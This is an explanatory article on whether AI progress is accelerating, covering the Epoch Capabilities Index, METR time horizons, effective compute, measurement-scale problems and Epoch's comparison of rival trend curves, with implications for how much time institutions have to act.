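# Is AI progress accelerating, and how much time does that leave to build institutions?

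## What would it mean for AI progress to be accelerating?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is accelerating if AI systems are gaining ability at a rising rate. Nearly everyone agrees that the systems keep getting better, but people disagree about whether they are improving faster than before, which is much harder to establish. The answer matters to anyone who has to plan around AI progress, including companies, investors, and the legislators, regulators and diplomats whose work takes years.

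Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

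### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

A model here means a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. The models discussed here are mainly large language models, which produce text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks with software tools.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a grab bag of tasks plus a score, such as the fraction completed. FrontierMath, for example, consists of 300 hard mathematics problems, and a model that solves 150 of them scores 50%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this usually takes one to three years.

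Tracking AI progress over many years therefore requires a measure that remains useful longer than any single benchmark. The two most important for this subject are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which METR introduced. The research group Epoch AI calculates the ECI by statistically combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general capability. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need to do the task.

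The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date. The public frontier includes only released models, and it lags behind because developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Claims about the pace of AI progress are normally about one of these frontiers, not the average model. For instance, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by default counts a model only if it beat every earlier model when it was released.

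Suppose the best model scores 130 on some index in January and 140 the next January. Those scores are levels, and the growth rate is ten points a year. If the score rises another ten points the following year, progress is steady. If it rises fifteen, the growth rate has increased, which means progress is accelerating. Detecting acceleration takes at least three scores over time, so a single model can't show it, however impressive it is.

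### Four patterns that go by one name

People use "acceleration" for at least four different shapes. The invented scores below show each of them beside steady progress.

| Pattern | Score in years 0 to 5 | Gain in each year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| One-off jump | 100, 110, 135, 145, 155, 165 | 10, 25, 10, 10, 10 |
| Trend break | 100, 110, 120, 140, 160, 180 | 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 |
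| Steadily rising rate | 100, 110, 122, 136, 152, 170 | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| Infinite at a finite date | 100, 104, 110, 120, 140, 200 | 4, 6, 10, 20, 60 |

A one-off jump makes everything arrive earlier by a fixed amount. In the invented example, the frontier moves a year and a half ahead of the old trend and stays there. An unusually large training run could do this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd considers that explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that looked like about six months of progress in two on the company's own version of the ECI. Todd reasons that if Anthropic had simply raised its spending on computation by an unusual amount, it had reached future capability early and could not keep raising spending at that rate.

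A trend break is a date when the slope changes and stays changed. In this case, the lead over the old trend keeps growing. By year five the lead is three years, because progress has reached 180, which steady progress would reach only in year eight. Anthropic's threshold is based on this pattern, since it compares two sustained rates.

A steadily rising rate has no such date. Each year's gain is larger than the last, and the usual reason to expect this is a feedback loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this loop. AI systems speed up AI research, and the results allow faster, more numerous and perhaps more capable systems, which speed up the research further.

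The bottom row of the table comes from the formula 80 + 120/(6 − *t*), where *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 6, the denominator approaches zero and the score grows without limit. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where the score becomes infinite a singularity. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, because every doubling takes the same time. In the hyperbolic series, the part of the score above 80 doubles in three years, then in a year and a half, then in nine months, and infinitely many such doublings fit into six years. No real quantity becomes infinite, and *From AGI to ASI* notes that practical limits typically slow the growth long before the singularity and bend the curve into an S, so the formula could describe only the period before those limits take hold.

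These shapes look alike early on, because one high reading could be a jump, a break or the start of a curve. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to its data, including a jump combined with a new slope, a single break, an exponential and a hyperbola. On any one measure, several of the faster-than-linear curves predicted about equally well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

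### The answer depends on the scale

If a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours over 28 months. Each gain is larger than the last, so a graph in hours curves upward. A graph of the number of doublings (the base-2 logarithm of the hours) is a straight line, because the count rises by one every seven months. The same data therefore show acceleration when progress is measured in hours, but not when it is measured in doublings.

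A shrinking doubling time makes the line curve upward even on a logarithmic scale. A seven-month doubling time means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 commentary on METR's revised estimates, puts the more recent pace at about a factor of ten a year, which works out to a doubling every 3.6 months.

The choice of scale also affects which curve fits best. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons in raw time, not logarithms, and placed the inflection point, after which gains per month start to shrink, on 6 June 2025. Such a fit minimises squared errors in hours, so the few longest horizons largely determine the curve and the early years have little effect. METR's estimates for two later Anthropic models fit poorly with shrinking gains, though the uncertainty on both is wide. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon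 of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in less than three months, has one of 719 minutes.

Acceleration has no fixed meaning without a scale, so here it means faster-than-linear growth on the ECI or a shrinking doubling time for time horizons. These two definitions are roughly consistent. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a constant seven-month doubling time corresponds to a straight line of between eight and nine points a year. The definition is demanding, because a time horizon that doubled every seven months for a decade would count as steady progress even though it would quite possibly transform the economy.

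Equal steps in the logarithm of a time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Doublings within that range require less improvement, so progress would seem to speed up as frontier models passed through it. Outside the range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the distortion is less of a concern for current horizons, which are measured in hours.

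### Does capability have a unit at all?

Agreeing on how to use the word "accelerating" cannot make ten points on an index represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI has that property, so talk of "exponential" progress or of "hitting a wall" is mostly malformed.

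Acceleration compares this year's gain with last year's, so measuring it requires at least an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. On an ordinal scale, as *On Measurement Scales* defines it, the numbers give only the order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. A claim of acceleration on such a scale therefore has no content. For example, the values 122, 136, 152 and 170 in the table above could be relabelled 120, 130, 140 and 150. The models would stay in the same order, but the growing gains between them would become equal.

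Ordinary benchmark scores fail the test. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Vaintrob makes the same point with FrontierMath, where a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. That gain might reflect a broad improvement in mathematical skill or one new trick that solves 60 similar problems.

The ECI is more sophisticated, but Lewis thinks it only moves the problem rather than solving it. The index's intervals depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along the same basic S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched for each benchmark. Switching all the benchmarks to another type of curve makes little difference. But if each benchmark can have its own type of curve, the index can only rank the models and can't determine how far apart they are.

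Time horizons have a real unit, the hour, but ability may not be proportional to it. If it were, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes, would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 293 minutes. Hardly anyone believes that of a routine version update. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) nonetheless treats ability as proportional to time horizon. It extrapolates a seven-month doubling time to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", while conceding that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

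Lewis also gives a reason to expect hours to be a misleading measure of ability. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with how difficult they find it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to establish how long the same tasks take, but few would call those engineers ten times as able. If time does grow exponentially with difficulty, exponential growth in hours is roughly linear growth in ability, which is a reason to use logarithms.

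One could reply that a scale only has to predict what people care about, not capture the essence of anything. A commenter on Lewis's essay describes the engineering approach as listing the outcomes that matter and the things that can be measured, then building a model to predict the outcomes from the measurements and checking it constantly. Lewis partly agrees. Thermometers were useful long before anyone had a theory of heat, even though mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly.

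Some evidence supports the reply. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which covers 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs is 0.73, and 0.68 when the two benchmarks are from different fields. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, from the statistics newsletter AB Statistical Consulting, found that Anthropic's version of the index accounts for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of its models' 50% time horizons.

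But a rank correlation supports only an ordering, which Lewis never disputed. The 99% comes from a small number of models from one company, and any two measures that climb steadily over the same period will track each other closely. Both results also only predict performance on other tests, and the link to performance outside tests is loose. According to Lewis, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of speed to a 20% gain. Equal steps on the index also don't reliably match people's impressions. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but an early version put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when most people had felt that the earlier gap was larger.

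The reply therefore supports some claims but not others. It cannot justify "five thousand times more capable", and comparisons of gaps that lie far apart on the index remain weak. Claims about a sudden change of pace are stronger, because any smooth relabelling of the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. A doubling of pace at that moment thus remains a doubling on every smooth scale. A suitable relabelling can flatten gradual curvature, so a trend break is a more robust finding than a steadily rising rate. However, the scale itself might have a kink at the level where the trend seems to break, for example where one set of tests gives way to another. Lewis suspects that this explains the break that several measures show in 2024.

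### Why the pace matters for institutions

Accelerating AI progress matters to a parliament because a law still takes the same number of months to pass, while models improve more in those months. Suppose a bill takes two years to pass, and the best model can handle one-hour tasks when work on it begins. If that task length doubles every seven months, the best model will handle tasks of about eleven hours by the time the bill passes. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the figure will be about a hundred hours, and rules written with the one-hour model in mind may no longer fit. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, was likely three to four years away on the existing trend, and that an acceleration could bring it within one to two. A two-year bill begun then would be in force before such AI arrived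 on the existing trend, but quite possibly not if progress accelerated.

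## Which indicators track AI capability over several years?

Like the ECI and the time horizon, effective compute, which expresses progress as an amount of computation, can track progress for longer than a single benchmark. All three measures have weaknesses that affect how well they can detect acceleration.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Like saturated tests, tests that are too hard can't distinguish between models. As Epoch AI points out, a very weak model and an even weaker one both score 0%. The lowest score is often above 0% in practice, since random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key often keep the highest score below 100%. Between these limits, scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve.

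Benchmarks in the same subject can be informative at different levels of AI capability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but only 19% on FrontierMath. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath. The mock AIME was running out of room to measure further improvement, while FrontierMath had hardly begun to be useful for tracking progress.

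Scores on a single benchmark can mislead anyone looking for acceleration, because they follow an S-curve. Even if models improve at a constant rate, their scores on a new benchmark will rise faster once they can solve some of its problems, then slow down when few unsolved problems remain. Someone who follows only that benchmark will mistake this pattern for a take-off and then a plateau in AI progress.

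A test with a very wide range of difficulty might avoid this. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the drawback using a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions. If the questions all have about the same difficulty, they measure ability near that level precisely and ability elsewhere hardly at all. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, only a few are informative about any given model, so its score is noisy. Adding questions reduces the noise, but somebody has to write them, including ones that no current model can answer.

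### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI borrows its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams where not everyone answers the same questions. In that theory, the chance that test-taker *i* gets item *j* right is

σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

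Epoch AI uses the same formula but treats a whole benchmark as one "item" and predicts a model's average score on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) chose this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks, and they wanted to include a wide variety of tests. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit doesn't use the models' release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

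The fit determines only relative positions. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by choosing two scores arbitrarily, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 for GPT-5. The Celsius scale was

 set in a similar way, by assigning values to the freezing and boiling points of water.

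In an invented example of this procedure, three models come out a year apart. Researchers give an easy benchmark to the old and middle models, and a hard benchmark to the middle and new ones. The table shows their scores, with the formula's predictions for the missing scores in brackets.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | (5%) | 0 | 130 |
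| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 | 150 |
| New | (98%) | 73% | 4 | 170 |

If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the old model's 50% on it means that its ability is also 0. The middle model's 88% on the same benchmark gives it an ability of 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) is 0.27, so the difficulty is 3. The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The old and new models never took the same test, but they can be compared because the middle model took both. If the old and middle models are anchored at 130 and 150, each unit is worth ten points and the new model gets 170.

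Progress in this example is steady at 20 points a year. It would look like a slowdown on the easy benchmark alone, where scores rise by 38 and then 10 percentage points, and like acceleration on the hard one alone, where they rise by 22 and then 46.

The example assumes the slopes. If only the middle model took both tests, nobody could work out the hard benchmark's slope. A slope of 0.5 would put the new model at 190 and the pace would seem to have doubled, while a slope of 2 would put it at 160 and the pace would seem to have halved. More overlap would fix this. For example, if the old model also took the hard test and scored 5%, the slope would have to be 1. But scores near the floor are imprecise, and a score of 3% would move the new model to about 166, while 8% would move it to about 178. So a few percentage points in an old model's worst results can determine whether progress appears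 to speed up. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score, partly to keep the scores stable.

The real index has a related weakness at the top end. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. Old models' scores can also change when Epoch AI adds new results, because it refits everything together. The choice of benchmarks matters too. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions.

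### Is one number enough?

A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A company that concentrates on coding will therefore seem to progress faster or slower depending on how many coding benchmarks the index contains.

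The index nevertheless tracks something broader than any single benchmark it combines. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, more than the index, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

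A model can score highly on benchmarks and still not be good at a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of the index. This affects measurements of pace only if the gap between scores and useful work changes over time. It could well change, because developers can train for the kinds of test that benchmarks contain. If they do so more intensively than before, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness.

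Ho and colleagues also tested how well the index detects acceleration. They generated benchmark scores from a simulated world in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, their method detected the change in two to three months. In simulations without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems right given that false alarm rate.

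### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, using 170 software engineering and research tasks of very different lengths.

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks with the same instructions the AI gets. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, typically out of about four attempts. According to Fithian, METR lacked usable human times for 29% of the tasks in the current suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

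Each AI model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail. The time a model takes doesn't affect its score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

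σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

This is the same formula that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon because a model is more likely to succeed on shorter tasks.

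When GPT-5 came out, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two horizons determine the whole curve, because their ratio of about 5.5 requires a *β* of about 0.81 with natural logarithms.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
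| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it should succeed in about a quarter of attempts at tasks that take a person a full working day, but fail a third of the time on one-hour tasks. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

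METR's times apply to someone new to the work, such as a freelancer, and its tasks are tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the ECI to extend METR's 80% horizons to recent models. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as those Google found. Naam also thinks the gap is growing. If it is, the benchmark trend overstates how fast AI is improving at real work, whereas a constant gap would not affect the doubling time.

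METR's *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its research list, summarises a study of nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. Time horizons in these fields grew at rates broadly similar to the original doubling time of seven months. Their lengths differed a lot, which suggests that the growth rate found in software applies to other fields better than the horizon lengths do.

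### What version 1.1 changed

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with version 1.1 because the best models were succeeding on too many of the tasks. METR updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute, but the move had a fairly small effect on the results.

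The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty at the top. Under the old suite, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and under the new one it was 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

After METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With old models lower and new ones higher, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The measured pace therefore rose by about a quarter, mainly because of the change in tasks. The doubling time from 2019 onwards stayed at 196 days, but that figure is partly based on old estimates, which METR had to carry over for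 the models before GPT-4.

In March, METR revised its estimates again to correct a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20% and probably explains why METR later gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes instead of 320.

### Where the time horizon runs out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that Version 1.1 was close to saturation within weeks of its release. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't, to bound the model's ability from below and above. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks to set an upper bound. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95% interval around the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3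 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours.

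Near the ceiling, the horizon also depends heavily on decisions that have little to do with the model, such as which tasks to include. When METR reran the estimate for Opus 4.6 using only its private tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of public research-engineering tasks caused almost all of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them are probably genuine, so the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

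In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than the model really did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The 50% horizon fell because the logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the mistakes makes the curve steeper, so a more reliable model can have a shorter 50% horizon.

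Errors in the human times also create a bias. In METR's analysis, 80% of the estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably overestimated too. Correcting for this might lower them by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A bias that grows as models approach the longest tasks in the suite could be mistaken for acceleration.

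The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time would be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, since those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

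### What comes after version 1.1

Longer tasks are the obvious answer, but four attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work would take four months of an expert's time, and some of the attempts would fail. Meanwhile, the models keep improving. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, but relied partly on information from Anthropic.

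One replacement is MirrorCode, a benchmark of very long programming jobs. According to METR's research list, by April 2026 AI agents could complete some jobs that would take people weeks, such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program. In July METR also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures how good an agent is at optimisation, and tried it on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

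*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the main successor on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new chart includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

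Acceleration is harder to detect when AI improves at different rates on different kinds of task. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Progress on checkable tasks could therefore speed up while progress in judgement stays steady or slows, and a benchmark suite made up almost entirely of checkable tasks would not show the difference. Including open-ended tasks helps, but people have to grade them, so scores take longer to produce and are harder to compare between years.

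### Effective compute

Effective compute measures progress by the amount of computation older methods would have needed to match a new model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of computation, and last year's methods would have needed 600 units to produce one equally good. The new model then has an effective compute of 600 units, and its developer's methods are six times as efficient as last year's.

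Ho and colleagues estimate this from the ECI together with training compute, the computation used to train a model. They assume that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so differences in capability should come from computation. The average *k* was 0.168.

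They then calculated *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, measured on the original, unscaled index, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have to use *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much. Better methods were thus cutting the computation needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year.

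The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with plausible annual improvement ranging from none to fiftyfold. It depends on *k*, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families. The calculation also assumes that new methods help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test. The calculation is harder for recent models because their developers often don't publish the training compute, and because reasoning models owe part of their performance to the computation they use while answering, which *F* leaves out.

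A more basic limitation is that effective compute cannot independently confirm that the ECI is accelerating. With a constant *k*, the logarithm of effective compute is the capability score divided by *k*, plus a constant. If the ECI starts rising twice as fast, so does the logarithm of effective compute, whatever the value of *k*. Effective compute can still help explain an acceleration. If capability speeds up while training compute grows at its old rate, then on this model the methods must be improving faster.

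| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | General performance across many benchmarks | Length of well-specified tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete | Computation the old methods would need to match a new model |
| Span of years | Mainly 2023 onwards, with sparse data for earlier models | 2019 onwards, with changes of task suite | At most that of the index, for models with known training compute |
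| Main weakness | The scale depends on which benchmarks it includes and how they overlap | Too few long tasks with measured human times | A very uncertain estimate of what extra computation buys |
| Value as a detector of acceleration | Quick to respond, but prone to false alarms | Good for models well within the range of the suite, poor near its ceiling | Little independent value when derived from the index, but useful for separating causes |

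## How can a real change of pace be told from noise?

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scatter around any trend line, partly because some models are unusually good or bad for their time and partly because the scores are imprecise. So two or three strong releases in a row can look like a faster trend. The simplest way to measure the pace is to divide the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases.

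| From | To | Gain | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 (126.19) | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 (137.63) | 11.44 | 1.96 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 (136.64) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.00) | 13.36 | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.00) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 (162.48) | 12.48 | 0.84 | 14.9 |

These scores come from Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 answer straight away. The other three are reasoning models, trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

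Imprecise scores alone can't explain the difference between 5.8 and 14.8 points a year. Epoch gives 90% intervals of 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5. Measuring from the bottom of GPT-4's interval to the top of GPT-4.5's raises the slower pace to only 9.5 points a year, while the faster pace falls only to 13.3 if measured from the top of o1-mini's interval to GPT-5's score.

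The near-identical rates of 14.8 and 14.9 points a year are much weaker evidence that the pace held steady after GPT-5. If the calculation starts with o1, the next record-setter after o1-mini, the pace up to GPT-5 drops to 11.5 points a year, and progress seems to speed up by 30% afterwards. The pace varies even more over shorter periods. It was 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and 6 from then to Fable 5. With only two endpoints, we can detect a large difference between long periods, but we can't tell when the change happened or whether it was a single jump or a new rate of progress.

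### Comparing rival curves

A better method uses all the models that count and compares several possible trends. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis is a good example.

The first step is to decide which models count. Besides its default set of record-setting models, Epoch tried the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two daily series. One carries the best score forward until a new model beats it, and the other draws a straight line between successive records. The choice can change the measured pace. No model in the September data beat Fable 5 during the summer, so extending the record to 1 September lowers the pace since GPT-5 from 14.9 points a year to 11.7.

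Epoch then fitted eight curves to each series. In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can change once, with a jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Can change once, without a jump |
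| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

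Epoch tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit, a method known as cross-validation. Choosing the curve closest to the existing scores would be a mistake, because the best quadratic always fits them at least as well as the best straight line, which is a quadratic with *c* = 0. This is true even if the extra bend only follows noise.

In one step of the test, we might fit a straight line and a quadratic to the five record scores set from March 2023 to June 2024 in the September data: 126.19, 126.51, 127.61, 128.80 and 130.00. The line predicts a score of 129.8 for 17 December 2024, and the quadratic predicts 139.2. OpenAI released o1 that day, and it scored 142.7. For the two records set in the next six months after June, by o1-mini and o1, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 10.5 points for the line and 3.2 for the quadratic.

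The quadratic is much more accurate on this step, but the same curve predicts a score of 192 for June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 162. It did well at six months partly because it happened to bend upward just before reasoning models arrived, so one step is weak evidence. Epoch used an expanding window, so the next step adds o1-mini to the data, refits every curve and predicts the models released after it. Epoch then averaged the errors over all the steps. Its main test used predictions up to six months ahead, a horizon it chose in advance. Over a shorter horizon the curves' predictions would barely differ, and a longer one would leave too few test cases.

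Epoch also checked whether the best-performing curve depended on a single AI model. It repeated the comparison after removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series, and counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test. On three of its four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best.

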